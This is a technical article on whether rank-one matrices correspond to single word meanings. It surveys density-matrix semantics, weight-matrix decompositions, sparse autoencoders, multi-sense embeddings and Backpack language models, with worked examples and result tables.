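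Whether a model learns the directions step by step depends on the assumptions. Karkada and colleagues proved that it does when the weights start out aligned with the eigenvectors, and gave a less rigorous argument for small random weights. In real word2vec, the directions mix slightly during training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model of next-token prediction in which a reweighted loss makes the model learn all directions at the same time.

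There is also no evidence that large language models pass through a rank-one stage. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks output matrices during pretraining, after subtracting the average row. In Pythia models, the dominant directions took shape early, moving most between training steps 128 and 512. In OLMo 2 7B, 512 directions explained nearly all the variation at steps 150 and 1,000, and later checkpoints needed many more. Fewer than 512 might have been enough at those early steps, but the results don't come close to showing that any of these matrices had a rank of one.

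## Where a rank-one matrix does stand for one meaning

A rank-one embedding matrix puts every word's vector on the same line. The idea that rank one means one meaning works better when each word has its own matrix, as in research that represents words with density matrices. Physicists use these matrices to describe quantum systems whose exact state they don't know.

### A matrix for each word

Suppose a word has senses with vectors v₁, v₂, … of length one, and that it occurs in these senses with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Its density matrix is

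$$\rho = \sum_i p_i\, v_i v_i^\top$$

Each vvᵀ is a d by d matrix whose rows are all multiples of v, so it has rank one. If the sense vectors are perpendicular, the rank of the sum equals the number of senses. The eigenvalues of a density matrix are never negative and add up to 1.

Meyer and Lewis (2020), in *Modelling Lexical Ambiguity with Density Matrices*, give the example of "bright", supposing that it means "shiny" twice as often as "clever". If the two senses are perpendicular, with shiny = (1, 0) and clever = (0, 1), then

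$$\rho_{\text{bright}} = \tfrac23\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&0\\0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

The usual measure of ambiguity is the von Neumann entropy, computed from the eigenvalues λₖ:

$$S(\rho) = -\mathrm{tr}(\rho\ln\rho) = -\sum_k \lambda_k\ln\lambda_k$$

The entropy of the density matrix for "bright" is about 0.64. *Quantum Methods for Managing Ambiguity in Natural Language Processing* (Eisinger, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this entropy ranges from 0 for a single pure state to ln d for an even mixture over all d dimensions. The entropy is also the logarithm of the matrix's effective rank, because the singular values of a density matrix are its eigenvalues and already add up to 1, so "bright" has an effective rank of 1.89.

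The best rank-one approximation of this matrix keeps the "shiny" part and drops the "clever" part. After rescaling, the entropy is 0 and the word has one meaning, which is the intended result of the rank-one proposal. But the approximation always keeps the more common meaning, so "bright" would mean "shiny" even in "a bright student".

This result depends on the senses being perpendicular and not equally common. If their vectors were 60 degrees apart, the rank-one approximation would lie 15 degrees from "shiny" and 45 degrees from "clever", and so blend both. If the senses were perpendicular but equally common, every direction in their plane would give an equally good approximation, including the one halfway between them.

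Context can choose a sense without such a cut. One way to combine two density matrices, which Meyer and Lewis call Phaser, is

$$\rho_a^{1/2}\,\rho_b\,\rho_a^{1/2}$$

Suppose the matrix for the context "student" has weight 0.1 on the shiny direction and 0.9 on the clever one. Combining it with "bright" and rescaling gives 0.18 for "shiny" and 0.82 for "clever". The entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.47, and the rarer sense now has most of the weight. If "bright" had already lost its "clever" part, the result would be "shiny" in any context.

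### Rank one without a single meaning

Any ordinary word vector v can also be turned into a matrix vvᵀ, which has rank one even if v mixes several senses. For example, the vector v = √⅔ shiny + √⅓ clever gives

$$vv^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.47\\0.47&0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal is the same as in the density matrix for "bright", but the entropy is 0. By this measure, the vectors that Arora and colleagues describe as sums of senses would all be unambiguous.

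The two matrices differ only in their off-diagonal entries. The value uᵀρu measures how well a meaning u fits a word with matrix ρ. Both matrices give 0.67 for "shiny" and 0.33 for "clever". For a blend halfway between the two, the density matrix gives 0.5 and the single vector gives 0.97. The single vector therefore fits the blend, which is not a meaning of "bright", better than it fits either real meaning. A density matrix with perpendicular senses never fits a blend better than it fits its most common sense.

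*Open System Categorical Quantum Semantics in Natural Language Processing* (Piedeleu, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2015) deliberately uses the fact that a normalised sum of vectors still has rank one. It gives a polysemous word a single vector and reserves higher rank for homonyms. For example, a bank can be a financial institution or the building it occupies, and "I went to the bank" usually refers to both. The paper treats these two senses as one coherent concept, with a rank-one matrix. Adding the unrelated sense of a river bank raises the rank.

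A rank-one matrix in this system therefore represents a coherent concept, which may still have several dictionary senses. By the same reasoning, "newspaper" could have rank one and still mean both the organisation and the object. Piedeleu and colleagues identify a word's separate concepts by clustering the contexts it occurs in, so the rank depends on how finely the clustering divides those contexts.

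They tried the method on five ambiguous nouns, each combined with two adjectives and two relative clauses. All 20 phrases had lower entropy than the noun alone. The entropy of "vessel" fell from 0.25 to 0.01 in "vessel that sails", whose matrix is almost rank one, but that of "bank" fell only from 0.21 to 0.20 in "water bank". They present this as a preliminary test.

### Entropy and ambiguity in larger tests

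Meyer and Lewis learned density matrices for a much larger vocabulary. Each matrix was 17 by 17, which makes 289 numbers, close to the 300 of the ordinary word vectors they used for comparison. They built the matrices in several ways:

- **Context2DM**, their baseline, clusters the contexts of each word and mixes the cluster centres.
- **Word2DM** adapts word2vec to learn a matrix B for each word, with BBᵀ as its density matrix.
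- **Multi-sense Word2DM** treats each column of B as one sense. For every occurrence of the word, training updates only the column closest to the context.
- **BERT2DM** adds up the outer products of the vectors that BERT produces for a word in different sentences, after reducing them to 17 dimensions. PCA and SVD are two ways of doing this reduction.

They then compared the entropy of each word's matrix with its number of senses in WordNet:

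| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Context2DM | −0.081 | −0.043 |
| Word2DM | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| Multi-sense Word2DM | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| BERT2DM (SVD) | 0.367 | 0.418 |
| BERT2DM (PCA) | 0.405 | 0.463 |

Even at the highest Pearson correlation, entropy accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the number of senses. WordNet also lists related senses separately, so its counts don't measure homonymy in particular. Frequent words tend to have more senses and to occur in more varied sentences, which could explain part of the correlation.

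The models were also tested on the meaning of ambiguous verbs in short phrases. In "young woman file long nail", for example, "file" should be closer to "smooth" than to "register". Scores are Spearman correlations with human similarity ratings, and the table gives the best result for each kind of model.

| Phrases | Existing methods | Multi-sense Word2DM | BERT2DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 0.397 | 0.328 | 0.170 |
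| Subject, verb and object | 0.304 | 0.365 | 0.045 |
| With adjectives (2012 data) | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.122 |
| With adjectives (2013 data) | 0.314 | 0.345 | 0.187 |

Multi-sense Word2DM beat the existing methods, including BERT, on three of the four data sets. Its lead is less secure than it looks, because no single version was best on all four. The five-sense version that did best on the first three scored 0.309 on the last, slightly below BERT.

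BERT2DM's entropies matched WordNet best, but it did poorly at choosing the right sense. This may be partly because it trained on at most 20 million words, compared with 2.8 billion for multi-sense Word2DM. Still, a matrix can reflect how ambiguous a word is without helping much to resolve the ambiguity.

Low entropy after combining words doesn't guarantee the right meaning either. In multi-sense Word2DM, the entropy of "run" fell from 1.491 to 0.144 in "The family run the hotel", so the effective rank fell from 4.4 to 1.2. This drop alone doesn't show successful disambiguation, because Phaser lowered the average entropy for every model tested. With Context2DM, the average fell below 0.01 on all four data sets, so the matrices had almost exactly rank one, but the correlations with human ratings stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

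### The line shared by sentences with the same sense

In ordinary word vectors, a sense can also correspond to a line. In *Geometry of Polysemy*, Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016) looked for this line in the sentences around a word, not in the word's own vector. They took about 20 content words around each occurrence and found the three directions that best accounted for those words' vectors, so each context became a three-dimensional subspace of a 300-dimensional space.

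They hypothesized that when a word has one meaning, the subspaces of its contexts all pass close to one line. They tested this on "typhoon", which occurs in 14,829 contexts in Wikipedia. The cosine between the vector for "typhoon" and a context's subspace averaged 0.693, compared with 0.305 for random contexts. For "crane", the subspaces of contexts about machines passed close to one line, and those of contexts about birds passed close to another.

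To find such a line, Mu and colleagues choose the unit vector u that lies closest to all the subspaces. If P_c is the projection onto the subspace of context c, this means maximising

$$u^\top\Big(\sum_c P_c\Big)u$$

The best-fitting line is given by the eigenvector of the summed matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Dividing the sum by its trace gives a density matrix, so finding the line amounts to reducing that matrix to rank one. The result represents one sense because all the contexts in the sum use the word in that sense. If the sum included contexts for both "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine, the same procedure would return the line that best fits the combined contexts, which might represent neither sense.

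The contexts don't come with sense labels, so the method also has to sort them by sense. It starts with a chosen number of random lines, assigns each context to the nearest one, recomputes the lines and repeats. With five lines for "columbia", it found the Canadian province, the record label, the university, the District of Columbia and the river. For one sentence about the District that also mentioned a school and New York City, it gave the correct sense a probability of 70% and the university 13%.

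These lines separate the senses of one word, but Mu and colleagues found them unsuitable as sense vectors for a whole vocabulary. Two random lines had an average cosine of 0.889, compared with 0.134 for two random word vectors, so lines for unrelated meanings were often less than 30 degrees apart. The researchers couldn't explain this crowding. Because of it, they used the lines only to label each occurrence of a word with a sense, then trained ordinary word vectors on the labelled text.

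### Singular directions in weight matrices

Density matrices and context subspaces are separate from a language model's weights. Researchers can also look for meanings in the rank-one parts of the model's weight matrices. The simplest way to get these parts is the singular value decomposition, which researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, applied to GPT-2. They multiplied each singular direction by the output matrix and read the tokens with the highest scores.

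Many lists had an obvious theme. One attention head near the end of GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In the later layers, about 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest directions seemed interpretable, whereas random matrices showed no themes. The researchers judged this subjectively, accepting a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted a theme and rejecting some because they clearly mixed several themes.

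The strongest direction was usually one of the least meaningful. In attention heads, it mostly separated very common tokens from very rare ones. The best rank-one approximation of such a matrix would keep this direction and discard the directions for writing and newspapers.

The two ends of a direction can also have different meanings. One direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Deleting it, a rank-one change to the weight matrix, mainly affected the scores of words related to its theme. But the deletion can't remove fire and leave ice, because both belong to the same rank-one part.

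### Parts chosen by what they do

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that the model can use independently, and these don't have to be perpendicular. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, which splits all the weights of a network into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the next step, which uses rank-one parts and learns to predict which ones are necessary for an input.

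Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Part c reads the input x along V_c and writes to the output along U_c. As in sparse coding, the number of parts can exceed the rank of the matrix. Training requires the model to still work when any combination of the parts an input doesn't need is weakened or removed. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

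Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, each of rank at most 768, so singular value decompositions would give at most 18,432 parts in total. They provided 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each position in a text.

Many parts have a recognisable function. In the second layer, one responds to "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another to words about time and place such as "December", "South" and "far". These functions are not word senses, since one part can respond to many words and one word can activate many parts. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embedding and output matrices, so they don't show whether an embedding table would split into parts that each have one meaning.

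The decomposition describes the model only approximately. Using only the parts judged necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some ways of removing the supposedly unnecessary parts, found by a long enough search, also ruined the predictions.

Rank one was not enough to give each part a single job, even here. Suppose one part reads direction V₁ and another reads an unrelated direction V₂, but both write U. Their sum is

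$$U V_1^\top + U V_2^\top = U\,(V_1+V_2)^\top$$

which again has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions. Some parts took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether V·x was strongly positive or strongly negative, much like the direction for fire and ice. They added a penalty on parts that are needed too often, which encourages the method to split them.

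### Swapping two associations

A part may not do what its label suggests, even if the inputs that activate it share a theme. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) edited a model to test whether parts match their labels. Their method decomposes only what the model needs for chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one high-rank remainder.

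Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the method to a 12-layer model and two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". It found 248 parts, some needed for only one of the lines. They then took two pairs of these specific parts, swapped and rescaled their output directions U, and left their input directions V unchanged. The model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the parts stored these associations, because the method hadn't trained them to work after such a swap. They acknowledge that this is an easy case, because both associations are short memorised sequences.

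They also decomposed what the four-layer model from Bushnaq and colleagues' study needs for CSS, a language for styling web pages. One part responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. This result comes closer to polysemy because the part distinguished two uses of the same kind of whitespace, presumably using context from earlier layers.

A single part can thus have a narrow meaning, but a model needs many parts to cover a language. The edit on "numpy" and "pandas" needed two output directions to exchange, and a rank-one weight matrix has only one.

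## How models and methods separate word senses

A transformer uses the same input row for "bank" in every sentence, so it can separate the word's senses only in its hidden states. In Svozil's terms, the row belongs to a token type, a vocabulary entry, and the hidden states belong to the token's occurrences in a text.

### How context moves the hidden state

At each position, an attention head gives weights that add up to 1 to the positions it can read. It then adds a weighted average of what it reads there to the current vector. Take the earlier row for "bank", (0.25, 0.75), where the first coordinate stands for rivers and the second for money. Suppose a head simply copies what it reads, and at "bank" in "the river bank" it puts a weight of 0.9 on "river", whose vector is (1, 0). The remaining weight falls on "the", which has neither component. The hidden state becomes

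$$(0.25,\ 0.75) + 0.9\,(1,\ 0) = (1.15,\ 0.75)$$

The cosine between the vector for "bank" and the river direction rises from 0.32 to 0.84. In "the savings bank", with "savings" at (0, 1), the same head produces (0.25, 1.65), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the money direction. The two occurrences of "bank" started from the same vector, and their cosine is now 0.67.

The head only added something, so "the river bank" still has a money component of 0.75 until a later layer subtracts it.

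GPT-style models read from left to right. In "the bank raised its rates", the hidden state at "bank" can't use the later word "rates", so the model has to work out which sense of "bank" is meant at later positions.

### Attention heads that find the deciding word

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that separate word senses in the Pythia models. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the adjective shows whether "lamb" means the food or the animal. People had rated how related the two uses of each noun were. In the best layer, the distance between the noun's two hidden states explained 15% of the variation in these ratings for the model with 14 million parameters, 52% with 410 million and 60% with 6.9 billion. The comparable figure for agreement among people was 64%.

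In the smallest model, one head in the third layer put an average of 76% of its attention on the adjective. This attention grew during training at about the same time as the model got better at telling the senses apart. Disabling the heads that Rivière and Trott identified made the model worse at distinguishing the senses.

The adjective always came directly before the noun, however, so a head that always attends to the previous word would look just as good. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted "kind of" between the two words and, in another test, used a verb to determine the meaning. The small model's heads performed poorly after such changes, but several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the word that determined the meaning.

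### Hidden states that converge while predictions diverge

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through all the layers of three models. They compared a word's hidden states in two sentences by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. These are the distances for words with unrelated meanings (means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models):

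| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The hidden states moved closer together again in the late layers, even though the next-token predictions that Scott and colleagues read from each layer kept diverging. This is possible because the output matrix can amplify small differences in direction. Words whose senses are related, such as "mouse", showed the same pattern.

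Whether these distances measure word senses is less certain. Some sentence pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", are identical through the ambiguous word, so a left-to-right model must have the same hidden state at that word in both. Other pairs differ in much more than the word's meaning. Scott and colleagues checked that reordering the words of a sentence changed the hidden states less, but they didn't test how far apart the hidden states are for two unrelated sentences that use the word in the same sense.

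They also copied the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. In GPT-2, about 34% of the top ten predictions matched those for the source sentence when they copied the state in an early layer, 78% in a middle layer and 97% in a late one. The late-layer match is almost automatic because hardly any computation follows. The middle-layer result is more informative because it suggests that most of the context relevant to the prediction had already reached the word's position by then.

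### Spelling and meaning in neuron activity

Ait Hou and Hwa did include pairs with the same word and the same meaning. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word, and sorted pairs of them into four groups:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both about money | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
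| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they computed the cosine between the MLP neurons' activity at the two words. If the average similarities are s_both, s_word, s_meaning and s_neither, according to what the two words share, their measure of the influence of spelling is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{word}} - s_{\text{meaning}}}{s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{neither}}}$$

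Suppose sharing a word raises the similarity by w, sharing a meaning raises it by m, and the two effects add up, as they roughly did in the data. Then R = (w − m)/(w + m). R is 0 when spelling and meaning matter equally, and 1 when only spelling matters.

In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the share due to spelling, (1 + R)/2, fell from about 87% to about 65%. Shared spelling still produced more overlap than shared meaning in the last layer. In ELECTRA, which reads text in both directions, R dropped to 0.25 by the middle layers but rose again to 0.54 by the last. Ait Hou and Hwa had synonyms for only 251 of their 407 words, but those 251 didn't differ significantly from the others in how similar their two senses were.

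We would expect a high R in the first layer because both senses of a word enter the model through the same input embedding row. In GPT-2, the input rows alone give an R of 0.71, nearly the same as the first layer. In Llama 2 13B, R rises from 0.82 for the input rows to 0.91 in the first layer, so early neurons may strengthen the effect of spelling before later layers reduce it.

Fewer than 1% of the neurons in each layer of GPT-2 responded very differently to a word's two senses. Disabling these neurons lowered the model's accuracy at predicting words that fit the right sense from 73% to about 65%. Disabling neurons that responded similarly to both senses lowered it by less than one percentage point.

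Even the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa classed as blind to the sense carry some information about it. On a separate set of 20 ambiguous nouns, a classifier identified the sense in 88.3% of cases using all of GPT-2's neurons, 89.8% using the most selective quarter, and 83.6% using only the neurons classed as blind. Small differences across many neurons can evidently add up to a usable direction, although no single neuron shows it clearly.

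### Deleting a few directions or keeping only one

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove the effect of spelling. For 62 words, they subtracted the average neuron activity for a synonym from that for the word, which should cancel the shared meaning and leave the word form. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of these differences and deleted the first k from the neuron activity. The table shows the gap s_word − s_meaning and the ratio R, averaged over layers.

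| Directions deleted | GPT-2, gap | GPT-2, R | Pythia-1B, gap | Pythia-1B, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Deleting 20 directions lowered R by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. The paper's text gives these figures as reductions of the gap, but the gap shrank by about 60% and 66%. With 50 directions deleted, shared meaning produced more overlap than shared spelling.

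The gap between the two similarities can shrink without a word's senses moving apart. In GPT-2, deleting 20 directions changed the similarity between two senses of a word by 0.019 and between synonyms by 0.054. The paper lists the first change as a rise and the second as a fall, which would widen the gap, so the signs are probably reversed. If so, the deletion mostly made synonyms more alike and hardly separated the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa tested disambiguation by selecting neurons rather than deleting these directions, so it is unclear whether the deletion helps with disambiguation.

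This is nearly the opposite of a rank-one constraint. If the columns of Q are the k deleted directions, at right angles and of length one, the two operations on an activity vector a are

$$a \mapsto (I - QQ^\top)\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a \mapsto uu^\top a$$

Removing k = 20 directions from GPT-2's MLP layers leaves 3,052 of 3,072 dimensions, while a rank-one approximation leaves one. The 20 directions come from a comparison designed to isolate word form, whereas the best rank-one approximation keeps the direction with the most weight. If that direction mainly reflects word form or frequency, the approximation keeps what Ait Hou and Hwa wanted to remove.

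The deletion also acts on neurons that have already received context, unlike a constraint on the embedding matrix.

### Sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

Sparse autoencoders represent a hidden state using many more directions, called features, than it has dimensions. If this works as intended, "bank" should activate one feature in texts about money and another in texts about rivers.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders separate word senses in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, they recorded which autoencoder feature the word activated most. This top feature should be the same in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and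 different when it isn't.

In GPT-2 small, the feature activations for two meanings of a word were much further apart than the hidden states they came from. The top feature for "space" promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" in a sentence about astronauts, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" in a sentence about a gap between teeth. But when "ball" meant a dance, the token its top feature promoted most was "oons", which completes "balloons". The most active feature may therefore have little to do with the word's meaning.

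Larger dictionaries gave higher accuracy up to about 64 times the width of the model, or roughly 49,000 features, with no clear gain beyond that. Ait Hou and Hwa found results compatible with such a limit when they examined two sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, with 32,000 and 128,000 features. In five layers, 18% to 33% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and the fourfold increase in size made little difference. In Pythia-410M, the share reached 36%.

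Some of these features are shared for good reason. A feature for nouns, for example, should respond to both senses of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa single out one feature that responded alike to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and treat it as a sign of word form. But this feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word and may track something very general.

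Minegishi and colleagues also found that a plain ReLU separated meanings better than TopK and JumpReLU, two newer activation functions developed to rebuild hidden states more accurately with fewer active features. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning.

Their evidence about which parts of the model separate senses is harder to interpret. Different meanings got different top features more often in deeper layers, and more often in attention output than in MLP output. But an autoencoder that activates features at random would get the best possible score on this measure, because it would hardly ever repeat a feature. Attention outputs also had a lower overall score, because they gave different features to the same meaning more often.

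A sparse autoencoder does not change the model, so its main drawbacks are the extra network and the information lost in reconstruction. Minegishi and colleagues' standard version represents each 768-dimensional vector using 24,576 directions. By default, they trained it on sentences from the same collection as the test, so it might perform worse on other text.

### A separate vector for each sense

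Before transformers, researchers tried to solve the problem in the embedding table itself by giving each sense its own row. The learning method then has to decide how many senses a word has. Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, made this decision one occurrence at a time. An occurrence of a word joins sense z with probability

$$P(z) \propto \begin{cases} N_z \times \text{fit of } z \text{ to the context} & \text{for an existing sense}\\ \gamma \times \text{fit of a new sense} & \text{for a new one}\end{cases}$$

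where N_z is the number of earlier occurrences in that sense and γ sets how readily the method creates a new one. To use the vectors in a sentence, one can either pick the likeliest sense or average the sense vectors by their probabilities in that context.

The averaged version improved the correlation with human ratings of word similarity in context from 0.646 to 0.670. Li and Jurafsky suspected that such tests were too artificial, so they also fed the vectors to small neural networks for practical tasks. They included ordinary vectors with more dimensions to make the comparison fair. Each 100-dimensional sense vector in the table is a word's ordinary 50-dimensional vector followed by its averaged sense vector.

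| Task | One vector, 50 | Senses, 50 | One vector, 100 | Word + senses, 100 | One vector, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| Parts of speech | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Opinion of film reviews | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
| Opinion of phrases | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
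| Relatedness of sentences | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| The same, with an LSTM | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.850 |

Sense vectors significantly outperformed ordinary vectors of the same size on tasks involving parts of speech, relations between nouns and relatedness of sentences. Doubling the dimensions of ordinary vectors produced most of the same gains. A single 100-dimensional vector per word did at least as well as 50-dimensional sense vectors on every task except relatedness, where it was worse by 0.001. The advantage of sense vectors was no longer significant when an LSTM, a more capable network for sequences, processed the sentences.

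Li and Jurafsky suggest that a single vector holds a word's senses in a mixed form, and that a network using the vector can extract the information needed for its task. This is consistent with Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' work, in which classifiers could recover several senses from one vector. Their results also count against a low rank, because Li and Jurafsky found that more dimensions helped the simpler networks on every task. However, a method that assigned occurrences to senses more accurately could have produced larger gains.

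More recent work extracts sense vectors from a trained language model. *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) collects each token's last-layer hidden states over a large text, groups them into k clusters and stores the centre of each cluster as a sense vector. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) does the same with up to 2,000 occurrences per token. Storing ten sense vectors per token instead of one would take 386 million numbers rather than 38.6 million at GPT-2's size. A fixed k also gives several sense vectors to tokens that have only one meaning. If hidden states converge in late layers, as Scott and colleagues found, clusters in the last layer may depend more on which word is likely to come next than on the sense.

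### Senses that don't exist

Methods that find senses without a dictionary often split a single meaning in two. Shi, Sun and Hu (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Multi-Sense Word Embeddings via Extended Robust Principal Component Analysis*, examined a published set of 300-dimensional sense vectors. Both senses of "cat" were close to "dog" and other animal words, and words like "Berlin" and "eventually" also had several senses.

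These errors followed a pattern. Shi, Sun and Hu took the differences between the sense vectors of each word, made them the columns of a matrix M, and split the matrix into three parts:

$$M = L + E + S$$

L has low rank, E consists of small random errors, and S is zero except for a few large entries. The word pairs that best matched the main directions of L were all false senses, mostly of adverbs, conjunctions and proper names. Real differences in meaning showed up in S. The size of a pair's column in S was 3.35 for "prime" (as in prime minister and prime number) and 2.75 for "yard", but 0 for "cat".

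They then deleted the main directions of L from every sense vector. Deleting three directions raised the correlation with human ratings of similarity in context from 0.598 to 0.654. Ordinary principal component analysis did almost as well, reaching 0.653 with five directions deleted. Both scores are the best across different numbers of directions, so they may be slightly too high.

In this case, the low-rank part of the matrix contained the errors, and the real ambiguities lay outside it. A rank-one approximation of M would have kept the strongest pattern of false senses and discarded most of the difference between the two meanings of "prime". The deletion improved the vectors because it removed only three to five of the 300 directions.

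Finding word senses automatically is still difficult even with large language models, judging by the title of *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026).

### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built several vectors per word into the language model itself. A Backpack has k sense vectors for every token, usually 16, and these don't depend on the context. A transformer reads the text but only decides how much weight each sense vector gets. The vector that the model uses for its prediction at position i is

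$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, c_\ell(x_j)$$

where c_ℓ(x_j) is sense vector ℓ of the token at position j and the weights α are never negative. The output matrix then turns o_i into logits. Each sense vector therefore always raises and lowers the same tokens' logits, and context changes only by how much.

For the word "science", one vector favours "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". Hewitt and colleagues stress that the vectors reflect what helps to predict other words, so they aren't dictionary senses. Vectors with the same number often have similar roles across words. Vector 3, for example, tends to favour the next token, such as "cutter" after "pizza".

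A Backpack uses a shared nonlinear network to compute all 16 of a token's vectors from its single embedding row. The vectors lie in the same d-dimensional space, so the model adds vectors for each word without adding dimensions.

Hewitt and colleagues trained smaller versions with different numbers of sense vectors:

| Sense vectors per token | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 | 38.5 |
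| 4 | 75.6 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5 | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2 | 24.0 |

A token's k sense vectors form a k by d matrix. If that matrix had rank one, all the vectors would lie on one line, and the token would behave much as if it had a single sense vector. The first row of the table, where each token has one sense vector, is therefore close to a test of the rank-one idea for individual words, and it has by far the worst perplexity. Going from one vector to four adds less than 2% more parameters, so the extra parameters can't explain much of the improvement.

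An ordinary transformer doesn't need several embedding rows per token, because its layers can change a token's vector depending on the sentence. By contrast, a Backpack can only make weighted sums of fixed vectors.

The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters and matched the perplexity of a 124-million-parameter transformer (20.1 and 20.2), but it took about 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at predicting the last word of a passage (37.5% correct against 34.9%) but worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues didn't train larger Backpacks, so it is unknown whether the design would match transformers at the sizes in use today.

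Removing one association from a word is easier in the Backpack than in an ordinary transformer. For many names of professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", the Backpack's sense vector 10 made the stereotypical pronoun more likely. In simple test sentences, the Backpack's preferred pronoun, "he" or "she", was on average 4.34 times as likely as the other. Setting the profession's vector 10 to zero reduced this ratio to 2.88. In the ordinary transformer, the ratio was 7.02, and removing the direction between "he" and "she" from the profession's embedding row reduced it only to 6.72.
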